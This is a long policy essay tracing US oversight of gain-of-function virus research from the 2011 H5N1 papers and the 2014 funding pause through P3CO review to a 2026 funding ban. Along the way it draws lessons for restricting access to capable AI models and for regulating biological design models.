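The findings also came into routine use. The CDC includes results from this kind of research in the tool it uses to rank flu viruses by pandemic risk. *Back to the Future* (2018), a review of lessons from the 1918 pandemic, reports that WHO's surveillance network uses such information for rapid risk assessments when a potentially pandemic virus appears. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (December 2024) that viruses with relevant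 changes get priority for risk assessment and vaccine development.

These examples show that officials have used the findings, but not that the findings improved their decisions. The main doubt is whether laboratory results apply to other strains. Adam and colleagues cite work in which changes that had made older H5N1 strains transmissible between ferrets did not have that effect in a more recent strain. They judged in 2017 that the promised benefits had "yet to materialize". Simon Wain-Hobson had argued in *Pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) that such experiments would neither predict a pandemic nor produce better vaccines. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Undark that the H5N1 studies had yielded nothing new for developing countermeasures for people.

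I find the surveillance claim plausible but modest. The findings gave health officials another reason to examine some viruses before others, which is useful when they don't have time to examine every sample. The findings did not provide a reliable forecast, and even the NSABB majority had not promised one.

Those benefits may not have required publication to everyone. The CDC and WHO, which led the response in Cambodia, would surely have been among the first approved recipients, so a working system of restricted sharing could have given them the same warning. It would have served unexpected users less well, such as a laboratory that nobody had thought to include or a critic who might have found a mistake. The National Academies mention two earlier papers, on mousepox and botulinum toxin, that some experts came to regard as less useful for misuse than they had first seemed, and note that this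 might not have emerged if only a small group had read them.

The risks are no easier to measure. The National Academies heard the argument that nobody had misused the sensitive findings already in print. Two former NSABB members, Michael Imperiale and David Relman, replied that in 2000 someone could have said the same about flying airliners into buildings. A few years without misuse are weak evidence about an event that may be very rare and very destructive.

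### Lessons for release to selected users

I think the H5N1 case shows that selective release is hard to improvise, although it is often cited as proof that selective release does not work. The government advised restriction first and then tried to work out how to restrict access within a few months, across national borders and with no organisation in charge. An AI developer that wants to limit a model to approved users can do this work in advance. Before announcing the restriction, it needs to settle who may apply, who decides, what happens to foreign applicants and who answers for mistakes.

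A hosted AI model avoids one of the worst problems because its developer can end a user's access, whereas the government could not have taken back the withheld pages of a paper once it had shared them. But a developer that gives the model's weights to selected users faces much the same difficulty as NSABB did, because each recipient is another place the weights could leak from.

Hosting does not help with deciding who deserves access. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a strong claim to the details, and a channel that served mainly American laboratories would have left out many of the people who needed them most urgently. The same could happen with a model that finds software flaws, if its developer admits large domestic companies but excludes foreign hospitals or the volunteer programmers whose code those companies use. The developer should not be the only judge, because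 it has a commercial interest in the answer, much as NIH had an interest in research it had funded.

Finally, a restriction should have a planned end. NSABB's advice of December 2011 named no date or event after which the journals could print the rest. Imperiale and Relman later suggested a better approach, in which selected researchers get early access to reduce the danger and everyone else gets the information once they have done so. This resembles how software companies handle a vulnerability, with a countermeasure in place of the patch. It makes sense when a countermeasure is achievable. Otherwise the people in charge have to decide how long they can restrict the information, and the Geneva group doubted that they could restrict it at all once it had been sent to laboratories around the world.

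## What did the gain-of-function funding pause of 2014 to 2017 achieve?

The H5N1 dispute was about two papers that scientists had already written. In October 2014, the US government intervened at an earlier stage of research by pausing funding for some experiments of this kind. The pause lasted just over three years and held up 21 projects, 10 of which later went ahead under exemptions. It gave officials time to set up a new review system, but it did not settle whether the experiments were worth their risks.

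### Three accidents and two petitions

Three safety lapses came to light in the summer of 2014. In June, CDC staff moved anthrax samples to less protected laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead. CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 people as a precaution and that nobody had fallen ill. The CDC had also sent the Department of Agriculture a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and Frieden did not hear of it until about six weeks after the recipients noticed. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox from 1954 on the NIH campus. At least two held live virus, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*.

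None of these lapses involved gain-of-function research, as NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) acknowledges, but critics of the research inferred its risks from them. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told CIDRAP that people make mistakes even in one of the world's most expert laboratories. A mistake with an engineered, transmissible virus could endanger everybody, whereas one with a virus that does not spread between people mostly endangers the staff. Joseph Kanabrocki, an NSABB member, worried that the government was singling out gain-of-function studies for problems that could occur in any laboratory handling pathogens. Both had a point. The accidents were good evidence that careful people make mistakes, but they had no bearing on how useful the experiments were.

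On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), with 18 original signatories, called on scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. It also wanted a comparison with safer ways of doing the research. The signatories included Marc Lipsitch and four people who had served on NSABB.

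Two weeks later 36 scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied under the name Scientists for Science. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, they were confident that such work could be done safely and thought well-run laboratories were a better defence than limits on types of experiment. They also argued that research results are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes risks and benefits hard to assess accurately. They therefore doubted that the assessment the Cambridge group wanted to wait for could capture what the research was worth.

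The two camps were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Michael Imperiale signed both statements. He and Arturo Casadevall, who signed only the Cambridge one, wrote in a comment collected in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that they saw important benefits in the work, worried about safety and opposed a moratorium. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that some people at the Cambridge meeting wanted to call for a moratorium, but others found that too hostile to experiments. The group therefore focused its statement on the assessment.

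### What the government stopped

The U.S. Government (2014) announcement of 17 October covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Agencies would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route. Testing of natural viruses could continue unless researchers expected the tests to have such an effect. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

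The government also asked researchers to voluntarily stop work that it or others were already funding. According to a U.S. Government FAQ (2014), however, agencies had stopped affected work under contracts, while the pause was voluntary for scientists with grants. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards, so a scientist who declined to stop could expect the money to run out.

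NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that 21 projects had been paused and that 10 of them had eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Nearly half of the projects qualified for an exception that the government had reserved for urgent needs. It is unclear from these totals whether the original definition had caught a lot of valuable work or officials applied the exception generously.

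The pause did halt the kind of experiments that had started the argument. Kawaoka had to put further H5N1 transmission studies on hold, even though the government had approved them. Fouchier had to do the same with his proposed work on H5 and H7 bird flu, which had also already been approved.

### Work that nobody meant to stop

The definition covered any influenza virus, including the seasonal strains that infect millions of people every winter. It also referred to mammals rather than people, so it could apply to a virus that researchers had adapted to make laboratory animals ill. The public radio station KBIA (2014) reported that the pause had affected efforts to develop a small-animal model of MERS, then a new disease.

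Flu researchers complained about the pause at an NSABB meeting five days after its announcement (NSABB, *Meeting Minutes*, 2014). Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who worked at a WHO flu centre, said the pause covered studies of how viruses escape vaccines, and that scientists need these studies to make better vaccines. Bill Sheridan of the drug company BioCryst warned that nobody could develop antiviral drugs under existing rules if the government stopped tests for drug resistance. Kawaoka said his laboratory had suspended work on a virus that would grow better in vaccine production. A White House official replied that agencies could make exceptions, but researchers first had to find out whether they needed one.

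Ryan Ritterson of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific told NSABB in 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. Some never found out whether it did. The official count of 21 projects therefore probably understates the pause's effect. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all of his laboratory's work on seasonal flu had gone on hold, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. Another virologist lost a few months on a grant for work with a strain he considered low-risk.

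People on both sides criticised the pause's wording. Casadevall called "reasonably anticipated" vague. Osterholm, a signatory of the Cambridge statement, doubted that the definition was adequate. Lipsitch thought it put too much weight on how ill a virus makes its host and too little on how well it spreads. At a symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Christophe Fraser said a very small number of experiments caused most of the concern, and warned against hindering animal models for SARS and MERS.

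Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained at the symposium that the wording mattered because many experiments fall in a grey zone, where informed people disagree about whether the benefits exceed the risks. All of these experiments stop if scientists must first prove that they are needed, but go ahead if the government must first prove that they are unacceptable. The pause shifted the burden of proof in American flu research towards scientists, at least temporarily, and a vague definition made the grey zone larger.

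### From one year to three

The government had hoped to finish in less than a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a policy. But NSABB took until May 2015, more than six months, just to agree on how a contractor should assess the risks and benefits.

The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, then spent eight months on the study. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes its design. The team estimated how much riskier it is to study altered flu viruses and coronaviruses than natural ones. It considered both accidents and deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. The full report ran to about 1,000 pages, and its numbers were open to dispute. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the 2014 symposium, had warned that even a good analysis would inform a decision but not settle it.

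NSABB also commissioned an ethical analysis, heard public comments and took its draft to a second National Academies symposium in March 2016. It approved its report that May. The main change was a much narrower target. The pause had applied to work that might make a virus either more harmful or more transmissible, while NSABB's "gain-of-function research of concern" covered only work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people, and capable of spreading out of control. The definition did not rely on a list of viruses, so it could also cover pathogens that the pause had left out.

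The board recommended that this small group of experiments receive an extra review before funding and continued supervision afterwards. It set out eight principles for judging them, including that the pathogen could arise naturally, that no equally effective and safer method was available, and that the laboratory could respond to accidents. The board accepted that some studies should never take place, but it preferred principles to a list of banned experiments. It also wanted the government to find a way to oversee such research regardless of who funded it.

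The White House issued guidance for agencies in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. HHS took another 11 months to turn it into a working policy, known as P3CO. On 19 December 2017 HHS published the policy and NIH lifted the pause.

### What the pause missed

The pause applied only to federal money, so companies, private foundations and foreign governments could go on funding the same experiments. The government could not enforce its request for a voluntary pause. In discussions, NSABB members called it inconsistent to oversee dangerous work only when the government paid for it. But the policy that replaced the pause also guided only federal funding decisions, so work funded by others still wasn't covered. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the pause should continue and should cover privately funded work too.

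This gap was smaller for virology than it sounds. Imperiale told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the riskiest gain-of-function research, and that only a handful were in the United States, where NIH had historically funded the work. American money also gave the US government some influence abroad, as it did in Fouchier's case.

Even for government-funded research, whether the pause applied depended largely on what officials expected an experiment to do. During the pause, NIH managers flagged proposed coronavirus experiments under a grant that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but an internal committee let the experiments proceed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that obtained the emails, and experts still disagree about whether any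 of the institute's work was gain-of-function research. But the episode exposes a weakness in the rule, which let the agency that had chosen to fund the research also decide whether the pause applied to it.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

The best-known participants ended the pause with much the same opinions as before. Kawaoka had complained to NPR (2014) that scientists would "never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk'". In December 2017 he told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. Fouchier hoped to resubmit his proposals. Lipsitch still thought the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, and that a proper review should reject them.

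*Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) suggests why arguments had so little effect. The study used published papers to compare 378 signatories of the two petitions. Virologists and immunologists mostly supported Scientists for Science, and their field predicted this even after accounting for their collaborators' views. Supporters of the Cambridge group came from more varied fields, and the people they had worked with were a better guide to their position. The study cannot prove that colleagues persuaded each other, and because the signatures date from 2014, it does not test whether the later assessment changed anyone's opinion. Edelmann and colleagues did not expect research to settle the matter, since both sides were weighing risks that nobody could know.

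Even basic facts remained in dispute. At the October 2014 meeting, the virologist Daniel Perez said that people might die for lack of a flu vaccine but that nobody had died from a flu virus released by a laboratory. Osterholm had told the same meeting that the H1N1 flu of the late 1970s came from a laboratory.

There was more agreement about which experiments needed special review. Lipsitch told CIDRAP that officials had defined the most worrying research appropriately "after extensive time and debate", and Inglesby also thought the new policy focused on the right pathogens. The new definition improved on the 2014 one because it let most flu research continue without special review and gave critics a clear category to argue about.

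*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis, 2025) argues that the process was too technical from the start. It holds that whether to run such risks was a political question for the whole country, and that scientists lost public trust by trying to settle it among themselves. NSABB did hold public meetings and take comments. But people watching the 2014 symposium online had already asked whether the public would trust decisions made by scientists alone, and the later policy left those decisions to a panel inside HHS.

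### An end that depended on a new policy

The 2014 pause had a target length of one year but no expiry date, unlike the researchers' own 60-day moratorium of 2012. It would end when the government adopted a policy for funding gain-of-function research, so critics did not have to fear that it would run out first, and supporters of the research had a reason to help write the policy.

This condition also let the government end the pause while the scientists still disagreed, because it required only a procedure for judging proposals one at a time. If the government had promised to wait until experts agreed that the benefits exceeded the risks, the pause might never have ended.

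The drawback was that researchers could not themselves meet the condition for ending the pause. When officials fell behind schedule, laboratories had to wait, even those whose work fell outside the narrower 2016 definition. The government could have let that work resume as soon as NSABB reported, 19 months before the pause ended, and kept the rest on hold.

Critics thought the condition was too weak. Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the new system working before the moratorium ended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, objected that officials had to find only that the benefits "justified" the risks, not that they outweighed them. Lipsitch expected the test for safer alternatives to be easy to pass, because researchers can always define a question so narrowly that only a dangerous experiment will answer it. Osterholm said the policy still did not settle who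 should see the results. Even after a three-year pause, Collins did not consider the policy "a particularly significant change".

A government could likewise pause work on a hazardous AI capability until a new review process is in place. Preferably, it would test the process before lifting the pause and let work resume early if it turned out to be harmless. But it could not rely on withholding public funding to enforce the pause, because private companies build the leading AI models with their own money, whereas NIH paid for most of the American gain-of-function research at issue.

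## How did P3CO review work, and why was it replaced?

Under the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) policy, which ended the funding pause in December 2017, an HHS panel reviewed the riskiest experiments before NIH or another HHS agency funded them. In almost five years, the panel reviewed three proposals and rejected none. Critics objected that it saw too few projects, worked in secret and had no authority over private research, while many virologists feared that stricter rules would slow the response to outbreaks. The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before that policy was due to take effect. The replacement, approved in July 2026, bans federal funding for some experiments that P3CO would have allowed after review.

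### One proposal under the 2017 rules

Suppose a university laboratory asks NIH to fund a study of whether a bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017), NIH first reviews the proposal for scientific merit. If NIH is considering funding it, staff must decide whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they think so, they must refer the proposal to HHS, which otherwise doesn't see it.

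HHS defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely both to spread very easily and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent, causing a lot of serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if it resulted from work that increased its transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature never counted as enhanced, however dangerous they were. HHS also excluded surveillance and vaccine development, including making strains that grow well in production, work that Kawaoka's laboratory had suspended during the pause.

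The bird flu study probably qualifies, since a virus that often kills people might gain the ability to spread between them. But NIH staff have to predict this before anyone does the experiment.

The panel's members have to cover fields such as biosafety, vaccines and treatments, law, ethics and biodefence, as well as the perspective of the funding agency. They consider the expected risks and benefits and the plan for reducing the risks, and they apply eight criteria:

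1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
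6. There is reason to expect that the researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government and the institution supervise the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion rules out creating a pandemic threat that nature would be unlikely to produce, since knowing about such a pathogen would do little to prepare anyone for a real outbreak. This explains the odd-looking requirement that a pathogen be dangerous for the work to be approved.

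If the proposal fails any of the eight criteria, the panel must recommend against funding. Otherwise it can recommend funding the proposal as it stands, or on condition that the researchers change some experiments or take extra precautions. NIH then makes the decision, writes any conditions into the grant, and reports what it did to HHS and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). HHS officials later said the panel's role was advisory because the National Security Council believed only the funding agency had the authority to award money or attach conditions to it.

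The framework also let HHS and OSTP jointly decide, after consulting other departments, that a particular pathogen no longer needed this review because of new information about its risks or benefits.

### What became of the three proposals

The fullest account of P3CO in practice is *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all concerning influenza and all from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

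Two of the projects the panel reviewed were on highly pathogenic bird flu. NIH had first funded them in 2013, and the 2014 pause had interrupted them. After the panel reviewed them in 2018, NIH followed its recommendations and let them continue. GAO checked the grant terms and found that NIAID had added what the panel asked for, including extra reporting requirements. Both projects have since ended.

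The panel judged the third proposal acceptable with additional precautions. NIH told GAO that it decided to fund the work only after a revision replaced the original methods with ones that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The panel was supposed to approve a proposal only if no safer method would serve equally well, yet everyone involved then accepted a safer method. The revised version may have answered a slightly different question, or the test may have been easy to pass, as Lipsitch had predicted in 2017. GAO does not explain who asked for the revision, so the case could show either that the review pushed the researchers toward safer methods or that the panel had approved a proposal it should have rejected.

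### Why so few proposals reached the panel

Three referrals may have been the right number. NSABB had designed the definition in 2016 to cover a very small group of experiments, and few American laboratories did such work. The CDC had received no requests to fund it, and the Food and Drug Administration had funded none. But the panel could examine only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, so nobody at HHS could tell whether the agencies were missing relevant ones.

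GAO's main complaint was that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain". The framework referred readers to examples in NSABB's 2016 report, but these mostly repeated the definition. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, although NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to include doubtful cases. That guidance is evidence against the suspicion that NIAID wanted to keep projects away from the panel, but it also suggests that the official wording was not clear enough to use.

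A project could also fall outside the definition, and so avoid review, because too little was known about the virus. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research group, had an NIH grant for work on bat coronaviruses, which NIH did not refer for review. Officials reasoned that the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they infected people, and that the experiments were unlikely to make them more dangerous to people. This was a defensible reading of the rules. NIH relied on its ordinary grant supervision instead, and added a reporting requirement when staff noticed a risk.

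NIH had asked NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate the system, and the board approved its report on 27 January 2023, nine days after GAO published its own, as Dev reported in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. The board now wanted to widen the definition it had recommended seven years earlier. It warned in its draft that too much emphasis on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead officials to overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The Covid-19 pandemic had shown that a virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough.

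Many virologists opposed wider rules. In a commentary published the day before the vote, 150 of them warned that needless restrictions "could leave humanity more vulnerable to future disease outbreaks", Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, told the board that more regulation could interfere with efforts to track the bird flu then killing millions of chickens. The 2014 pause had shown that loosely worded rules could interfere with such work, and whether new rules would do the same depended on how the government drafted the exceptions.

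### Secrecy and independence

HHS did not disclose who sat on the panel, what their qualifications were or how they applied the eight criteria. GAO therefore could not judge whether the panel had the expertise it needed. Once an agency decided to fund a reviewed project, HHS did publish a description of it.

The panel's chair wanted secrecy to protect its members, since staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. HHS also worried about revealing researchers' unpublished ideas, and NIH wanted reviewers to be able to speak frankly. These are good reasons to withhold names and unfunded proposals, but they do not justify hiding how the panel decides whether a risk is acceptable. GAO thought HHS could describe the members' expertise and its methods without exposing anyone. NIH already published the selection criteria and scoring rules for its ordinary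 grant reviews.

HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and explain the process publicly. It said it expected NSABB's work to inform its next steps. In a later report on pathogen research, described in CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO found that HHS still did not routinely tell the public about key risks and precautions.

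Critics also objected that NIH chose which of its own prospective grants went to the panel and then decided whether to follow the panel's advice. GAO did not list independence among the framework's shortcomings. It noted that a NIAID committee checked programme officers' judgement about which proposals to refer, and that a separate NIH body would screen the agency's in-house research. But the NIAID committee was independent only of the officer handling the grant, because it belonged to the institute that wanted to fund the research.

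Several proposals would have taken the decision away from the funding agencies. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for an ideal oversight system. Gerald Parker, a co-author, had also co-chaired a working group for NSABB's review (NSABB, 2023). In Congress, the Risky Research Review Act would create an eight-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, an arrangement praised in the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. Unlike the P3CO panel, this board would make binding decisions on whether agencies could fund high-risk research.

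### Research without federal money

P3CO covered only applications for HHS funding. Officials told GAO that when they wrote the policy, they believed the federal government paid for most of this research. By 2022 the White House still could not say how much private research there was. NSABB's advisers complained about the same gap, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens might take place in the private sector. But the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) cautions that nobody knows how much of that private research would need special review.

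One federal programme does cover private laboratories. Anyone who possesses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, must register with the government and accept inspections. But the programme covers only the agents officials have listed, and the CDC kept the Covid-19 virus off the list during the pandemic. Listing it would have required laboratories to report each positive patient sample, and the CDC could suspend such rules for no more than 60 days. In 2021 the CDC did list certain hybrids of that virus and the older SARS virus, after an institution voluntarily told officials about planned experiments.

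Supporters of the existing system argued that extra rules would raise costs and could push research to countries with weaker oversight. That argument is stronger against regulating every private laboratory than against asking companies to report the few experiments that could start a pandemic. With those reports, the government would at least have known how large the gap was.

### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

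In May 2024 OSTP merged P3CO with the rules on dual-use research of concern. Those rules, from 2012 and 2014, covered certain experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and relied mainly on universities and other research institutions to assess the risks. Some projects fell under both systems, including two of the three proposals reviewed under P3CO.

The new policy kept the distinction as two categories. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, now covered all select agents (68 at the time) and some other dangerous pathogens. Category 2 replaced the P3CO definition. It no longer required pathogens to be "highly" virulent and included those likely to cause moderate to severe disease. Making a pathogen better at evading existing immunity could now also bring a project into this category.

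The replacement policy dealt with the narrow definition better than with the other complaints. Category 2 proposals would still go to a departmental panel, but its members could not report directly to the head of the agency component that might fund the work. The Congressional Research Service saw no significant change in what the panel would look for or could recommend. The policy still did not cover private research, although OSTP strongly encouraged laboratories without federal money to adopt similar procedures.

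Institutions had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. OSTP also had to develop a strategy for research without federal funding. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House said the order would discourage the "subjective interpretation" that researchers had used to avoid oversight.

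The suspension had the same problem with definitions as the 2014 pause. On 7 May 2025 NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such research and told scientists to look for it in their existing projects, before the government had issued detailed guidance. In July NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, nearly twice as many projects as the 2014 pause had held up. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Others were disappointed that the order had not immediately banned the most dangerous research.

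OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### What the new policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition has two parts, and a project must meet both. First, the research must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or have "a substantial risk" of achieving one:

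- making a biological agent more harmful
- undermining immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or better able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and serious losses in farming or trade. Dangerous information can cause such consequences.

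The seven outcomes come almost word for word from the 2017 framework. Under that framework, the P3CO panel was to take extra care over proposals with any of these outcomes, but only if the work already involved an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. In 2026 the same list became the core of a ban covering a much wider range of organisms, including those that harm only crops or livestock. The new list also omits the 2017 allowance for work on immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification. Flu researchers had defended such work during the 2014 pause.

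The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. A footnote says officials should weigh the possible harm of some research against its contribution to countermeasures. But the policy lacks P3CO's clear exclusions for surveillance and for vaccine strains, so more will depend on how agencies interpret it.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, requires review but can be funded. It covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. This means that experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define the "substantial risk" that moves a project into the banned category. GAO found much the same problem with the phrase "reasonably anticipated".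 Mistakes now matter more because doubtful cases under P3CO went to a panel that could approve them, whereas the same doubt under the new policy can decide whether a project is eligible for funding.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

In 2026, the laboratory that wanted to find out whether bird flu could spread between mammals would probably have no case to put to a panel, because its project seeks one of the listed outcomes and could have severe consequences. But another laboratory might want to study how a flu virus damages the lungs, and think that some experiments might change which animals the virus infects.

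The lead scientist must first write an attestation stating whether the project meets either definition. An official at the university certifies that the application is accurate. The scientist and a university committee of at least five experts also prepare an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they then prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments. The plan must prevent the dangerous outcome itself, whereas under P3CO better containment could be enough to let a dangerous experiment go ahead.

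The agency then sends the case to a single government-wide board, which the policy calls an independent third-party review body. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases involving a declared emergency or national security. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. These rules address much of GAO's criticism about secrecy. The board's independence is less certain, because the funding agencies are responsible for setting it up and its members may include government officials. It also only advises the agency that wants to fund the work, while the board in the Risky Research Review Act would have had more power.

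The board may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year to find projects that scientists have failed to declare, but the policy sets no minimum. The P3CO panel had no comparable way to look for missing cases.

If a project unexpectedly turns into what may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report it can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also hold the university responsible. Grant agreements must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is a term from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

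Penalties give scientists a reason to take the attestation seriously, which P3CO did little to provide. They could also discourage harmless work, because a scientist who cannot tell where "substantial risk" begins may avoid the subject. During the 2014 pause, researchers stopped projects only because they feared the rules might apply, even though they faced no such penalties.

The policy covers a little more privately funded research. An institution that receives any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research and report each year on relevant projects funded from other sources. A company with no federal money has no such duty, although ignoring the policy may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation.

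### Biology done on a computer

Neither the 2024 policy nor its successor regulates most computational biology, including the protein and genome models discussed earlier. The 2024 policy at least asked institutions to supervise some of it voluntarily, whoever funded it. Its guidance singled out dual-use models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or of a novel biological agent or toxin. A university following that guidance would have had to consider the dangers of such a model before developing it, even if nobody there planned to make the organism.

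The 2026 policy drops this request. Scientists may develop computer models and use them to design new biological agents, provided that no "entity of concern" (a country, institution or person that the US government regards as a security risk) takes part. If they propose to make the designed organism in a laboratory, the normal rules apply. OSTP is also supposed to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. The policy does not specify what the group should do if it finds something alarming.

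There is a reasonable argument for this line. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and rules broad enough to cover every biological model would burden much harmless research, including vaccine research. Officials can focus on the step where someone turns a design into a living organism. Some AI executives also want stronger controls at that step. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed a letter asking lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records.

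The federal policy covers a laboratory only if it applies for federal money or belongs to an institution that receives it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people the policy doesn't cover can use the model to design something without submitting a proposal. The policy describes information as a possible source of serious harm, but treats a model that could produce such information only as something to monitor. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left viral data out of their training sets as a precaution, which neither policy would have required.

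### A mixed reception and an uncertain start

The government published the policy on 28 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a newspaper article, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, and that scientists, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting the risks of the rest.

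The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he saw some value in holding research abroad to American standards, but that at home the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears among infectious disease and biosafety specialists. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support.

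Agency guidance could settle some of these questions. Counting from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October to establish the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. On the day of publication, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists only that the agency was working with the rest of the government on implementation. As of early December, it was unclear whether the agencies had met either deadline.

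The suspension that began under the 2025 order continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists, so even scientists whose projects the board might approve have to wait.

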